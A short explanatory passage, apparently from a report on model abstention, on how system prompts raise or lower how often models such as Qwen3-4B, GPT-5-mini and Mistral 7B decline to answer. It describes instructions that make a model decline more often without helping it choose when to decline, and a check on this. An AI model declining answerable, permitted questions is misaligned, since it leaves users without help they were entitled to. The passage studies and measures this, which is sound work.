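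The company that deploys a model can make it abstain more or less often with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. Instructions can have a large effect in either direction. Li and Gu's instructions made Qwen3-4B abstain far more often on unanswerable problems, while the request for a best guess nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions. An abstention rate on a leaderboard therefore describes a model under one set of instructions.

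But instructions can also make a model decline more often without helping it choose when to decline, as the warning did for Mistral 7B in the multiple-choice tests. If the shop replaced its classifier with a chat model and told the model to pass uncertain cases to staff, the shop should check a sample of those cases. It could ask the model for its best guess on each one and count how many guesses were right.
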